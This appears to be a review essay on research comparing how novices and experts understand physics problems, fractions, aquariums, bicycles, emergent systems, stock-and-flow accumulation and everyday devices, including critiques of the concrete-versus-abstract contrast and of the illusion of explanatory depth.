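Jill Larkin proposed an explanation for such differences in her chapter of the 1983 book that Gentner and Stevens edited. In her account, a novice pictures the objects in the problem, such as blocks and ropes, and imagines what they will do next. A physicist can also build a second picture from forces, momenta and energies, which are invisible in the scene, and apply the laws of physics to it.

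Chi and colleagues considered whether an earlier version of this idea could explain why the doctoral students were slow, since the students would have had to build the physicist's picture before sorting the problems. They preferred the explanation that an expert guesses the type of problem early and uses that guess to interpret the rest. One physicist who thought aloud for them named her first candidate principle after reading a fifth of the problem, on average.

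They also gave two experts and two novices three minutes to say everything they could about each of 20 kinds of problem. On inclined planes, one novice talked about the angle, the mass of the block and whether there was friction, and mentioned conservation of energy only at the end. One expert began with Newton's laws and conservation of energy, explained when each could be used, and then went through much the same physical details as the novice. So this expert had concrete knowledge too, along with a set of methods and the conditions for using them, which the novice lacked.

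### What happened when others repeated the experiment

Researchers have often failed to reproduce the clear split between novices and experts found in 1981. *The Boiling-Frog Problem of Physics Education* (2025) calls the experiment notoriously difficult to replicate. *An empirical approach to interpreting card-sorting data* (Wolf, Dougherty and Kortemeyer, 2012) reports, from an informal survey of colleagues, that most attempts fail and that the failures go unpublished. An informal survey is weak evidence of how often replications fail, but the published follow-ups also found a less clear split.

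Hardiman, Dufresne and Mestre (1989) asked novices and experts to judge whether they would solve two problems the same way. Experts relied mostly on principles, but problems that merely looked alike sometimes misled them too. Some novices also reasoned from principles, and those who did so more often were better at solving problems.

Veldhuis had 94 introductory students and 20 physics professors, among others, sort sets of problems. According to Wolf and colleagues, he could draw no conclusion from two sets of ordinary textbook problems, one of which imitated the 1981 set. The expected difference appeared only with two sets he had built so that each problem had a single principle and a single surface feature. Even then, only the professors sorted as predicted, by principle, while the novices did something more complicated than sorting by object.

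Mason and Singh ran the largest of these studies. They gave 25 problems to 180 students in a physics course that used calculus, 223 students in two courses that used only algebra, 21 graduate students and 7 professors. Everyone sorted the problems into groups and wrote down their reasons for each group. The researchers rated a group as good if it was based on a principle that would solve the problems in it, and as poor if it was based on a surface feature such as a ramp.

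The original cards no longer exist, but Mason and Singh could identify seven of the problems from the 1981 paper and included them in the set for one algebra class of 109 students. In sorting those seven, 18% of the students used Newton's second law as a group, 31% used energy principles and 44% used linear kinematics, the description of motion in a straight line. The 1981 tables list none of the eight undergraduates under any of these groups. Only 19% of the students in the algebra class had a group for ramps, compared with half of the 1981 undergraduates.

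Mason and Singh suggest that the undergraduates in the 1981 study may have forgotten their physics, whereas their own students were still taking the course. That seems unlikely to explain much of the difference, because Chi and colleagues report that the undergraduates had just finished a semester of mechanics. Wolf and colleagues suggest that teaching may have changed in response to the 1981 result. The two studies also used different sets of problems, and the 1981 study had only eight undergraduates, too few to give reliable percentages.

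Still, the students in the new study were far from expert. The calculus class put an average of 34.4% of the problems into good groups, and an algebra class averaged 18.7% on the same set. The professors did much better than the graduate students, and that gap was larger than the one between the graduate students and the calculus class. Yet Chi and colleagues had called graduate students experts. Their 1981 experiment may therefore have compared two points fairly early in training, in which case a clean split between the groups would be surprising.

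Some professors also made mistakes, assigning a problem to the wrong principle, but they corrected themselves when asked to reconsider it or outline a solution. Students sometimes knew more than their labels showed. One explained that he had labeled a group "friction" because so many problems involve forces that "force" seemed too vague. A researcher who saw only his label would have concluded that he had not noticed the underlying law.

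The idea that there is one correct, expert way to sort problems is harder to defend outside introductory mechanics. In a study by Lin and Singh that Wolf and colleagues describe, three professors rated how other people had grouped quantum mechanics problems. They sometimes preferred another person's groups to their own, and two of them disliked calling any grouping good or poor. M. U. Smith (1992) found unexpected differences in how genetic counselors, faculty and students sorted genetics problems. Counselors and faculty are both experts in genetics, but they use it for different work.

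### How much of the variation comes from expertise?

Wolf and colleagues wanted to compare how people sort problems without first deciding what an expert's groups should look like. They had 18 physics professors and 23 novices sort 50 problems, and treated every pair of problems in the same group as a link. The distance between two sorters is the number of links you would have to add or remove to turn one person's groups into the other's. If one person puts problems A and B together and leaves C alone, while another puts B and C together and leaves A alone, the distance is 2.

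The researchers then looked for the patterns that accounted for most of the differences among the 41 people. The biggest pattern had little to do with physics. It separated people they called stackers, who made a few large groups and often put a problem in more than one, from spreaders, who made many small groups. Professors and novices could be either. They differed from each other only in the second-biggest pattern.

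That ranking partly reflects how they measured distance. A group of ten problems contains 45 links, but splitting it into two groups of five leaves only 20. Two professors who see the same laws in the problems can therefore be far apart on this measure if one divides them more finely. Wolf and colleagues did find a difference between professors and novices, using an analysis that didn't include information about who belonged to which group. They add that a person's groups also depend on how that person likes to sort things.

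The choice of problems matters at least as much. In their conference paper of the same year, *Differentiating expert and novice cognitive structures*, the three researchers report that a surprisingly small number of carefully chosen problems can separate experts from novices. In his doctoral dissertation, *Expert and Novice Categorization of Introductory Physics Problems*, Wolf (2012) says the problems should be easy, come from a wide range of chapters, and need different solution methods. He calls such a set "rigged".

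The difference between experts and novices can be real even if only carefully chosen problems reveal it, because a test needs suitable questions to detect a difference. But if the two groups differ clearly on some sets of problems and hardly at all on others, neither "concrete" nor "abstract" describes how either group thinks in general.

### "Who thinks concretely?"

Smith, diSessa and Roschelle (1994), in *Misconceptions Reconceived*, raised a more basic objection. Under the heading "Who thinks concretely?", they took issue with Chi and colleagues and with Larkin for treating abstraction as the barrier between novices and experts. If novices have only concrete knowledge, nothing they already know can become part of an expert's understanding, and teachers have to supply all of it. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

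1. The sorting task asks novices about problems they cannot solve, so it does not measure what they are able to do.
2. When novices explain something familiar, they look for hidden causes and apply general principles.
3. Experts rely heavily on concrete things, such as written symbols.
4. So the words "concrete" and "abstract" do not separate novices from experts.

The 1981 results partly support the claim about incompetence. Four of the eight undergraduates had a group for problems they could not classify, in some cases because they did not know the equations. Someone who does not know how to solve a problem can hardly sort it by its solution, and may sort it by the objects it mentions instead. But Chi and colleagues also asked two novices who had earned an A in mechanics for their basic approach to a problem, and these two either described problem solving in very general terms or began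 listing equations. Even they could not name the principle they would use, so incompetence is not the whole explanation.

Smith and colleagues support the claim about hidden causes with a class discussion that diSessa led with education graduate students who had no physics background. He asked them what holds up a bicycle's frame. The students usually began by looking for a path of support from the ground to the frame, and suggested that the hub rests on the spokes below it, as a book rests on the pile beneath it.

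Students often gave up the idea that the lower spokes hold up the hub once someone pointed out that the spokes are under tension, because a spoke that is pulling down on the hub can't also be holding it up. Some already knew about the tension, and others needed persuading, for instance by the fact that a plucked spoke vibrates like a stretched rubber band. Some argued that spokes are so thin that they would crumple under a load. After ruling out the lower spokes, most came to accept that the hub must hang from the upper ones, although this had seemed implausible at first. Others proposed that the spokes lock the hub in place by pulling on it from all sides.

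Nobody can see tension or support by looking at a wheel, so to treat spokes and a pair of gripping hands as the same kind of thing, a person has to ignore nearly everything about their appearance. Smith and colleagues also point out that people naturally see a bouncing pulley as more like a bouncing inclined plane than like a floating pulley. People without training therefore group events by process when they recognize the process.

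Abstract reasoning can be wrong. The students often said that a tire supports the rim like a spring, because squeezing it raises the pressure inside. According to Smith and colleagues, the pressure rises far too little to support the rim, and the air pushes down on one part of the rim as much as it pushes up on another. The students applied a general principle about hidden pressure to a case it does not explain.

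The discussion is good evidence that novices can reason this way, but much weaker evidence that they usually do. diSessa had to persuade the students that he meant the question seriously, and he sometimes supplied the crucial observation himself. Smith and colleagues summarize what students typically said, but give no numbers and no comparison with physicists. The participants were also graduate students, who have more practice at arguing than most people.

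Whether experts' use of symbols counts as concrete thinking depends on what we mean by "concrete". Smith and colleagues observe that experts turn even very difficult ideas into algebra, which they can see and move around on a page. But the symbols stand for quantities that can't be seen, so an expert who writes F = ma is using something concrete to think about something abstract. The example supports their remark that "Abstract and concrete are slippery terms" better than it supports the claim that experts think concretely.

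### Experts keep their particular methods and their intuitions

As diSessa noted, people who have mastered fractions use general rules, such as converting to a common denominator or to decimals, mostly when nothing else works. Smith and colleagues add that beginners also choose their methods to fit the numbers. They report that 11 students who had mastered fractions, mostly in senior high school, used an average of 7.6 different strategies on eight comparison problems, while 10 elementary students who had just begun to learn fractions used about seven.

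About half of the masters, for instance, compared 8/11 with 7/15 by noticing that the first is more than ½ and the second is less. This method is quick and needs no calculation, but it works only when ½ falls between the two fractions. Both masters and novices showed that 12/24 equals 8/16 by noticing that each top number is half of the bottom one.

The novices mostly reasoned about drawings of things cut into equal parts, such as pies, whereas the masters mostly reasoned about numbers. But when an interviewer asked the masters to justify a rule, they often went back to the parts. They said, as a novice would, that 7/11 is more than 7/13 because elevenths are bigger than thirteenths. So the masters had kept their early picture of fractions and used it to support their faster methods. A count of strategies cannot show that the two groups understood fractions equally well, and the masters were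 school students, not mathematicians.

Sherin (2006), in *Common Sense Clarified*, looked for the same kind of continuity in physics. He filmed five pairs of university students, in their third semester of physics, as they solved problems at a whiteboard. In one problem, a heavier and a lighter block slide across a table from the same starting speed. Students he calls Alan and Bob had two conflicting intuitions, that the heavier block should stop sooner because more friction acts on it, and that it should be harder to stop because it is heavier.

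They settled the matter with algebra. The force of friction is μmg, where m is the mass of the block, g is the acceleration due to gravity and μ depends on the surfaces. Putting this into F = ma gives

μmg = ma, and so a = μg

The mass cancels, so the two blocks slow down at the same rate. Both intuitions were right, and the two effects exactly balance. Alan and Bob were surprised, but they used their intuitions to make sense of the equation. Bob could explain the result afterwards by saying that a boulder takes a harder push to stop than a pebble does.

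In another problem, a mass hangs at rest from a spring. Two other students, Jack and Jim, wrote that the spring's pull equals the weight, kx = mg, where k is the spring's stiffness and x is how far it has stretched. A careful derivation would add up the forces, with their signs, and set the total to zero because the mass is not accelerating. Jack had a stray minus sign and explained it away with a loose argument, because he already knew how the equation had to come out. Sherin thinks the students applied the p-prim of two influences in balance, and had learned to write any such balance as one thing equal to another.

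Sherin accepts that the students may simply have been taking a shortcut through physics they had learned formally. His study included no experts, and he calls his conclusions about expertise tentative. He adds to the case against a simple contrast between concrete novices and abstract experts by giving a plausible account of how people get from intuitions to equations, but he doesn't show that professional physicists work this way.

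### How experts might see a law in a problem

Chi's later account of expertise, in which surface features matter a great deal, starts from a puzzle in her earlier work. When her team asked experts and novices to circle the words that helped them judge how hard a problem was, both circled almost the same ones, so novices can tell which details are relevant. But when two physicists and two novices explained what had led them to their approach, the physicists described things that were not in the text, such as "a before-and-after situation".

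Chi and VanLehn (2012), in *Seeing Deep Structure From the Interactions of Surface Features*, propose that experts get from the words to the law by combining details. Take a 5 kg cart that starts from rest, rolls down a ramp without friction and reaches the bottom at 2 meters per second. How high is the ramp? A novice sees a cart, a ramp and a speed. An expert combines the mass with the height to get the energy at the top, and the mass with the speed to get the energy at the bottom. The expert then notices that the two must be equal:

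5 × 9.8 × h = ½ × 5 × 2²

This gives a height of about 0.2 meters. Now suppose that a block falls onto a spring and squeezes it. The objects are different, and so is one of the formulas, since the energy of a squeezed spring is ½kx². But the energy at the start again equals the energy at the end. In Chi and VanLehn's view, the two problems share this relation, and every novice already has the idea of equality. Novices have trouble because they have not worked out which two quantities are equal.

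The same idea explains how an expert can tell apart two problems about the same man on the same rope. The expert combines the masses with forces and accelerations when asked about tension, but uses heights and energies when asked about speed.

Chi and VanLehn call their hypothesis speculative, and they support it mostly by reinterpreting old results from very small groups. In one study, four experts and four novices summarized a textbook chapter on Newton's laws. All eight said that an action and its reaction are opposite in direction, but only three experts and no novices also said that the third law involves two bodies exerting forces on each other. diSessa's student J had a similar gap in her reasoning about the book sliding over a table.

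This account brings Chi's view closer to diSessa's, because experts build the deep structure they see from details that novices can also pick out. The two still disagree about what novices bring to learning. Chi and VanLehn elicit the combinations of details from experts and want teachers to show them explicitly to students, whereas Smith and colleagues would start from the students' own ideas.

### What survives of the contrast

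The contrast between concrete novices and abstract experts holds for one skill, sorting introductory mechanics problems by how one would solve them. People with more training tend to make more use of physical laws when they sort. The skill develops gradually, well past the level of training that counted as expert in the 1981 experiment, and it is easier to see with some problems than with others.

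The contrast is wrong about how people think in at least two of its senses. Novices can reason about things they can't see, such as the tension in a spoke, and experts don't always prefer the general rule to the particular case, since people who have mastered fractions choose a method to fit the numbers. The evidence is weaker on whether experts attend more to processes and novices more to parts. Chi and VanLehn report that two physicists mentioned processes 74 times and two novices only twice, but four people working on mechanics problems are too few to settle the question. Studies of aquariums, which have many living and nonliving parts that affect one another, provide a better test.

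A lay person who describes a system only in terms of its visible parts may still be able to reason about hidden ones. The students in diSessa's class could reason about hidden tension once they had a reason to think about it. The novices in these studies more often lacked knowledge of which hidden quantities matter, how to work them out from what they could see, and when a given principle applies. An explanation for lay people therefore doesn't have to leave out everything hidden.

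## How do lay people and experts differ on systems with many interacting parts?

Textbook mechanics problems usually involve a few objects and one or two laws. An aquarium has more interacting parts, including fish, plants, bacteria and equipment, and much of what keeps the fish alive is too small to see.

### The filter in an aquarium

Cindy Hmelo-Silver, an education researcher, analyzes how people understand such systems in terms of structure, behavior and function, a scheme that artificial intelligence researchers had used to reason about designed devices. Structures are a system's parts, behaviors are the processes by which the parts act, and functions are what the parts achieve in the whole system. *Comparing expert and novice understanding of a complex system* (Hmelo-Silver and Pfeffer, 2004) gives the example of an aquarium filter. The filter is a structure, and its function is to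 remove waste. Its behavior is trapping large particles, absorbing chemicals and converting ammonia into less harmful substances.

*Understanding Complex Natural Systems by Articulating Structure-Behavior-Function Models* (Vattam, Goel and colleagues, 2011) describes the bacterial conversion of ammonia to nitrate as a chain of states, each with a cause. Fish release waste that breaks down into ammonia, which is highly toxic to most of them. *Nitrosomonas* bacteria turn the ammonia into nitrite, so ammonia falls and nitrite rises. *Nitrobacter* then turn the nitrite into nitrate, which is less toxic than ammonia. Someone who thinks of the filter as a strainer might scrub it spotless, which can remove the bacteria and let ammonia build up.

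The same process can be a behavior in one analysis and a function in another. When we analyze the aquarium, a fish's respiration is a behavior that releases waste. When we analyze the fish, respiration is a function, and gas exchange is one of the behaviors that achieve it.

Hmelo-Silver and Pfeffer interviewed middle-school children, trainee teachers and aquarium experts, and coded what they said and drew. The novices concentrated on parts they could see, while the experts connected the parts with processes and purposes. Hmelo-Silver's *Challenges in Learning about Complex Systems* (2010) reports the same pattern from a 2007 study with Marathe and Liu, which also covered human biology. Novices mentioned functions occasionally and behaviors rarely, and tended to build their account around a single structure, such as the fish or the lungs. They differed from the experts in their understanding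 of behaviors and functions, but not of structures.

These results support the contrast between parts and processes better than the sorting experiments did. But the processes novices left out, such as the conversion of ammonia, were also invisible, so it is hard to tell from studies of aquariums whether people overlook processes in general or only invisible ones.

The experts also differed among themselves. Biologists thought about the whole ecosystem and how energy drives it, while hobbyists thought about how to keep fish healthy and get them to breed. The hobbyists' knowledge was more closely tied to concrete features of the tank, but they too understood behaviors and functions. Hmelo-Silver suggests that the hobbyist's model might help learners progress to the scientist's, but she calls this a conjecture.

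Education researchers often treat the differences between novices and experts as stages that learners go through. *Can structure speak for understanding?*, a study of trainee teachers' concept maps, says that learners identify the elements of a system before its mechanisms, and cites expert-novice research as confirming this. But comparing different people at one time can't show the order in which any of them learned.

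### A machine that people can inspect

Most of the processes on a bicycle are visible. In *Understanding Phenomena*, Penner (1998) compared nine experts with 18 novices, all of them university students who had ridden since childhood. The experts belonged to a cycling club and did all their own maintenance, while the novices did none apart from occasionally pumping up the tires.

Penner gave experts and novices cards naming bicycle parts, such as the chain, the fork and the brake levers, and asked them to group the parts that "go together" and explain why. A bicycle with labeled parts stood nearby. Experts and novices both made about four groups on average. Experts more often gave a functional reason, for example that the levers, brakes and wheels work together to stop the bike. Novices more often said that the parts were next to each other, and a few grouped the two wheels because both were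 wheels.

Penner concluded that only the experts consistently saw the bicycle as a set of functional systems, but his figures for this task support a weaker claim. Functional reasons were the most common kind for eight of the nine experts, but also for nine of the 18 novices. The difference would not have been statistically significant if one more expert had preferred another kind of reason.

The novices also did well when Penner asked directly which parts were needed for steering, shifting and braking. Between 72% and 77% chose enough parts for each system, not significantly fewer than the experts. They had trouble with the drive, the system that carries power from the pedals to the back wheel. All the experts chose enough parts for it, but only 33% of the novices did. The novices most often left out the gears.

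A larger difference appeared when Penner asked which part of each system was most important, and why. The table shows how many people gave a reason that connected the part to what the system does.

| System | Experts (of 9) | Novices (of 18) |
|---|---|---|
| Steering | 67% | 0% |
| Shifting | 67% | 17% |
| Drive | 78% | 5% |
| Braking | 78% | 44% |

Penner suggests that novices did better on braking because it is visible, simple and personally important. The rider squeezes a lever, which closes the brake on the rim. Visibility can't be the whole reason, since the chain and gears were just as easy to see on the bicycle in front of the novices. *Concept Maps to Assess System Understanding* points out that a rider only needs to know that pedaling turns the wheels, but someone who has to fix a fault may need to know what each component does. Penner chose his experts for the repairs they did,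 so his results may have more to do with repairing bicycles than with riding them.

Seven of the nine experts also said without being asked that the rider is part of the system. For example, moving back on the saddle while braking puts more weight on the rear wheel, which improves its grip. Only two of the 18 novices said anything similar, although Penner thinks that all of them shift their weight when they ride. They could do it without being able to explain it, so interviews can underestimate what people know.

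### Looking for someone in charge

A designer gave each part of a bicycle a fixed job. Other systems produce order that no part or person planned. Researchers call a larger pattern emergent when it results from many parts responding only to what is near them. A flock of birds is the usual example. In a computer simulation, birds can form a flock and turn together when each one only adjusts its speed and direction to those of its neighbors.

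People watching a flock tend to assume that it has a leader. Mitchel Resnick called this habit the centralized mindset. He described two high-school students who simulated highway traffic in which each car slowed down when another was close ahead and sped up when the road was clear. The students had included a radar trap to slow the traffic, and when they removed it they expected the cars to flow smoothly. Jams still formed, because the cars started at uneven distances from one another. The jams moved backward while the cars moved forward, because new cars joined at the back and others left at the front.

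Resnick's examples illustrate the habit of assuming a central cause, but they don't show how common it is. The assumption is a mistake when there is no central cause, but looking for one is often sensible. For example, an accident can cause a traffic jam, and an orchestra has a conductor.

Undergraduates and scientists who specialize in complex systems solve problems about them differently. The difference lies partly in what they know about such systems and partly in their basic assumptions about how things happen, such as whether order needs a controller, whether an event has one cause or several, and how much is due to chance.

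Everyone takes part in emergent events, such as crowds and queues, but Levy and Wilensky (2008) point out in *Inventing a "Mid Level" to Make Ends Meet* that most research had looked only at examples from science. They describe a way to connect individuals to the whole by thinking about a level in between, such as small groups. Someone who reasons this way has begun to explain the pattern without assuming a leader.

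Chi's explanation of why students misunderstand heating applies to emergent processes in general. In 2005 she proposed that people treat them as direct processes, in which an identifiable agent or a sequence of steps produces the result. For example, someone who treats the spread of ink through water as a direct process may think that the ink molecules head for the clear water and stop when the color is even.

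Ink molecules move at random and never stop. Suppose that 90 are in the left half of a dish and 10 in the right, and that one in ten on each side crosses the middle every second. After one second, 9 have crossed to the right and 1 to the left, which leaves 82 on the left and 18 on the right. A molecule on either side is equally likely to cross, but more leave the crowded side because more are there. Once there are 50 on each side, 5 cross each way every second, so the color stays even while the molecules keep moving.

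Chi argues that learners need a new category of process before they can understand this. Ayush Gupta, David Hammer and Edward Redish object that neither novices nor experts keep processes in fixed categories. A physicist may speak of heat as something that flows and a moment later explain it by the motion of molecules. Their objection fits the evidence on untrained knowledge better than fixed categories do, because people's answers change so much with the question. But a learner who can think in both ways still can't understand the ink example without knowing that random motion can produce a steady trend.

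### Why the water rises while someone turns down the tap

The ink stops spreading when the flows in the two directions are equal. The same rule governs anything that builds up or runs down, including water in a bathtub, money in an account and carbon dioxide in the air. Researchers call the amount that has built up a stock, and what enters or leaves it a flow:

rate of change of the stock = inflow − outflow

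A stock rises whenever the inflow is larger than the outflow, even if the inflow is shrinking.

Booth Sweeney and Sterman (2000), in *Bathtub Dynamics*, tested whether students at the MIT Sloan School of Management could use this rule. They gave the students graphs of how fast water entered and left a bathtub and asked them to draw a graph of how much water was in it. In one version, the tub starts with 100 liters and drains at a constant 50 liters per second. The tap starts at 100 liters per second, falls steadily to zero over four seconds, and then rises again.

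| Time (seconds) | Inflow (liters per second) | Outflow (liters per second) | Net flow (liters per second) | Water in the tub (liters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 50 | +50 | 100 |
| 1 | 75 | 50 | +25 | 137.5 |
| 2 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 150 |
| 3 | 25 | 50 | −25 | 137.5 |
| 4 | 0 | 50 | −50 | 100 |
| 6 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| 8 | 100 | 50 | +50 | 100 |

In the first two seconds, the net flow falls steadily from 50 to 0 liters per second, averaging 25, so the tub gains 50 liters. The tub is therefore fullest at two seconds, when the tap is running at half its original rate. It is emptiest at six seconds, even though the tap began opening again two seconds earlier.

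In one study, 150 students drew how a water level would change over time, given the inflow and outflow. Fewer than half drew it rising when the inflow was larger and falling when the outflow was larger, and only 40% put the high and low points at the right times. They did better on an easier version in which the inflow switched between two constant rates, but a fifth still got the rises and falls wrong. Nearly all of them had studied calculus, which covers the relation between the flows and the water level. One student with a doctorate in physics wrote the correct equations in the margin and then drew a curve unrelated to them.

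Cronin, Gonzalez and Sterman (2008), in *Why don't well-educated adults understand accumulation?*, showed 173 graduate students at MIT a graph of people entering and leaving a department store over 30 minutes. More people entered than left until minute 13, and more left than entered after that, so the store was fullest at minute 13. Almost everyone could read off when the most people entered (96%) and when the most left (95%). But only 44% could tell when the store was fullest, and 31% when it was emptiest. For the fullest point, 29% chose minute 8, when the number entering most exceeded the number leaving.

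Cronin and colleagues call this mistake the correlation heuristic, the assumption that a stock should follow the same pattern as its flow. To test it, they gave each of 282 students one of eight pairs of flows and asked them to draw the number of people in the store. Of the students, 54% drew the right shape. Of the wrong drawings, 71% copied the shape of the inflow or the net flow. The heuristic resembles the p-prim that more effort brings more result, because both lead people to expect a result to rise and fall with its cause.

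However, the error depends on how the data are presented. In another experiment, Cronin and colleagues presented similar data as a line graph, a bar graph, a table or written sentences. Students did about as badly with all four, but they made different mistakes. Among those who were wrong about when the store was fullest, 44% of those with the line graph chose the moment of greatest net inflow, compared with 3% of those with the table. With the table, 58% said the answer could not be determined. So many of the students lacked a way to work out the answer, and copied the shape of the graph if they had one. They did not all hold the same wrong theory of accumulation.

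Delays make such problems harder. Booth Sweeney and Sterman also asked the students about a factory that makes 10,000 items a week and keeps 50,000 in stock. Orders suddenly rise to 11,000 a week, but production takes four weeks to respond. By then the factory has lost 4 × 1,000 = 4,000 items from its stock. To replace them, it has to produce more than 11,000 a week for a while, for instance 12,000 for four weeks. Only 44% of the students drew production rising above the new level of orders, and 89% drew a production path that did not replace the missing items.

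Some of the students had played the Beer Game, an exercise in managing a supply chain in which orders and stocks typically swing up and down. They scored better on the factory problem, mostly because they drew swings, which necessarily took production above orders part of the time. One wrote beside the drawing, "Some sort of wild variation (this is the beer game, right?)". But the players were no better at making production and stock consistent with each other, so they had apparently learned how such a system behaves but not what causes the behavior.

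Misunderstanding accumulation can affect opinions about public policy. A government that cuts its deficit is still adding to its debt, only more slowly. Cronin and colleagues noted in 2008 that people were emitting greenhouse gases about twice as fast as natural processes removed them. If people emit 2 units a year and natural processes remove 1, then after emissions are cut by a quarter, the atmosphere still gains half a unit every year. Most adults in earlier experiments thought the concentration of greenhouse gases in the atmosphere would follow the same pattern as emissions.

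### Concrete thinking or missing knowledge?

The students in these experiments were not lay people in mathematics, and neither team compared them with people who manage stocks for a living. The experiments therefore can't show how experts and lay people differ, but they show whether making a system concrete is enough for people to understand it.

Putting the problem in a familiar setting, such as a bathtub, did not consistently help students, which suggests that abstractness is not the only source of difficulty. Cronin and colleagues gave 47 undergraduates the same graph with one of three stories, about a store, a bathtub or two cars. The students who could tell when the stock was largest made up 22% of the store group, 23% of the bathtub group and 38% of the car group, where the stock was the distance between the cars. Each group had only 13 to 18 people, so the experiment could have missed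 a moderate benefit. Booth Sweeney and Sterman compared the bathtub with a company's bank account. Students did better with the bathtub when the flows were constant in each interval, but not when the flows kept changing.

Students might also have understood how stocks work but not tried hard enough. Cronin and colleagues let some undergraduates leave a one-hour session as soon as they had answered everything correctly, and told them after each attempt which answers were wrong. On their first attempt, 16% correctly identified when the store was fullest, compared with 19% of a group without this incentive. By the sixth attempt, 81% had found the answer, but this is weak evidence of understanding because students could keep trying different points on the graph until they got it right.

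A better test is whether people can work out a stock when the arithmetic is very easy. Cronin and colleagues told 37 undergraduates that a store starts empty, and that 10 people enter and 5 leave every minute for five minutes. They asked how many people were in the store each minute. The answer is 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25, but 18 students got it wrong, and most of those wrote 5 every time. The researchers then gave everyone a short version of the usual problem. None of the 18 could say when the store was fullest, while 53% of the students who got the first task right could.

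About half of these students therefore seem not to have understood accumulation, at least in this form. Many of the others could add up a stock when told to, but didn't see that they needed to do the same in the next problem. diSessa would describe this as failing to recognize when a concept is relevant. Jensen (2005), in *Balancing Bathtubs in Math Class*, broke the bathtub problems into the pieces of knowledge they require, and used the high-school mathematics curriculum to predict which pieces new engineering students would have. The results largely matched the predictions, which also suggests that specific gaps in knowledge explain much of the difficulty.

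In most of the findings on aquariums and bicycles, novices could name parts and often knew what a system was for, but they could not explain the process by which the parts produced the result. Calling their knowledge concrete describes what they mentioned but leaves out this gap. Novices can also learn to ask about the process. In *Conceptual representations for transfer*, Sinha, Gray and colleagues (2013) followed a science teacher who had used the structure-behavior-function scheme to teach about aquariums for four years. Without being asked, she then made her own materials that applied it to cells and the human body. Because she was one experienced teacher, her case doesn't show how easily her students would do the same.

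There is also some evidence about how to teach the missing processes. Hmelo-Silver reports that learners understood more about what happens at the microscopic level when she and Liu organized linked pages about the aquarium around functions, starting from what things are for, rather than around structures. The learners still had trouble with behaviors, which she attributes to the static pages. Her group then built simulations in which learners could change the numbers of fish and bacteria and watch the effect on the water.

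## When is lay understanding too abstract, and expert understanding simpler?

People can know what a system is for but not how it works, as many novices did with aquariums and bicycles, and they may not notice the gap. Many say they understand everyday devices fairly well and change their minds only when they have to explain one. This kind of understanding is too abstract rather than too concrete. Research on decisions also complicates the usual contrast between lay people and experts, because it suggests that experts often rely on simpler ideas than novices do.

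### Rate, explain, rate again

Rozenblit and Keil (2002), in *The misunderstood limits of folk science*, gave the name "illusion of explanatory depth" to people's belief that they understand how something works in more detail than they do. Later accounts of their procedure, including *Understanding, fast and shallow* and Julianne Wilson's *Strength and Persistence of the Illusion of Explanatory Depth*, describe these steps:

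1. People learned to rate their understanding from 1 to 7. Explanations of a crossbow, with pictures, showed them what shallow, partial and deep understanding look like.
2. They rated how well they understood 48 items, such as a can opener and a zipper.
3. They wrote a step-by-step explanation of how four of the items work, and rated their understanding of those items again.
4. They answered a question that required knowledge of the mechanism, and gave another rating.
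5. They read an expert's explanation and rated once more how much they had known.

A zipper shows why the third step is hard. Anyone can say that pulling up the slider joins the two rows of teeth. But to say why the teeth hold, we have to know that the slider brings the rows together at an angle, so each tooth slips into the gap between two teeth on the other side. Once the rows are straight, the teeth can't pull apart.

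People's ratings fell after they tried to explain. They fell much less for facts, such as the names of capital cities, and for film plots, and did not fall for procedures, such as cooking pasta. Rozenblit and Keil concluded that people were not overconfident about everything. The difference may arise partly because people cook more often than they explain things. People can also tell when they have finished a recipe, whereas they can always explain a mechanism in more detail.

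Körner, Schütz and Petersen (2024), in *It doesn't matter if you are in charge of the trees*, found the same fall in rated understanding across three studies with 607 people in total. They had registered their main hypotheses and methods in advance. In the third study, 242 adults rated their understanding of devices at an average of 4.22 on a seven-point scale before explaining them and 3.82 afterward. In the second, 202 people, nearly all of them students, rated their understanding of zippers and flush toilets, and their average fell from 3.38 to 3.13. The effect is reliable, but it was less than half a point in these two studies.

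Körner and colleagues had trained judges rate the written explanations on the same scale, because a fall in people's own ratings doesn't prove that their first ratings were too high. In the third study, the judges gave an average of 2.92, far below people's own first ratings. But in the second study, the judges' averages for the two groups were 3.41 and 3.54, slightly higher than the first ratings. By the judges' standard, those students had rated themselves about right at first and then too low.

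### Knowing what a thing is for

Alter, Oppenheimer and Zemla (2010), in *Missing the Trees for the Forest*, proposed that the illusion of explanatory depth arises because people think about devices too abstractly. When people rate their understanding of a zipper, they think of what it does, holding two pieces of cloth together, and mistake knowing this for knowing how it works. Writing an explanation makes them think about the mechanism.

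In one experiment in *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* (Zemla and Corral, 2024), some people rated how well they understood "how a ballpoint pen works", while others rated how well they understood how the parts of a pen enable it to work. The second group's ratings started lower and changed less after they explained the pen.

Silk-Eglit and Kurtz (2011), in *Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing*, tested the same idea on 83 students, using a zipper and a hand-operated air pump. Some students followed the original instructions and simply rated how well they understood each device. The rest rated their knowledge of its physical and mechanical workings. With the new instructions, the drop in ratings was smaller for the zipper and disappeared for the pump.

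This is good evidence that the wording of the first question causes some of the illusion. But Rozenblit and Keil had already considered whether people confuse purpose with mechanism, and thought this explained only a small part of the illusion. They had found the illusion for natural phenomena too, such as tides and earthquakes, which have no purpose to confuse with their mechanism. The illusion was somewhat larger for devices, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance.

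Zemla and Corral looked for the confusion without asking for explanations. In their first experiment, 329 students saw pictures of 41 devices and rated how well they understood how each one works. Half saw the devices whole, and half saw them opened up or taken apart. Ratings averaged 5.37 for whole devices and 4.22 for those with their parts showing. Every device got a lower rating when its parts were visible, except a spray bottle, whose two ratings were almost the same.

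The students who saw the parts may have been thinking about mechanisms, as Zemla and Corral believe. But they may also have reasonably lowered their ratings because they didn't recognize some of the parts. The second experiment therefore used no pictures. Before each rating, some of the 381 students judged whether a statement about purpose, such as "People use alarm clocks in order to wake up on time," was true. Others judged a statement about a mechanism, such as the claim that scars heal because the body releases serotonin into the wound. None of the statements were about the devices the students were rating.

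Students who had judged statements about mechanisms rated their understanding at 4.84 on average, compared with 5.10 for those who had judged statements about purpose and 5.11 for those who had seen no statements. The last two averages are nearly equal, as we would expect if people normally think about purpose when they rate their understanding of a device. However, the mechanism group's average was only about a quarter of a point lower, and the questions about mechanisms were also harder. Zemla and Corral acknowledge that hard questions of any kind might make people more modest.

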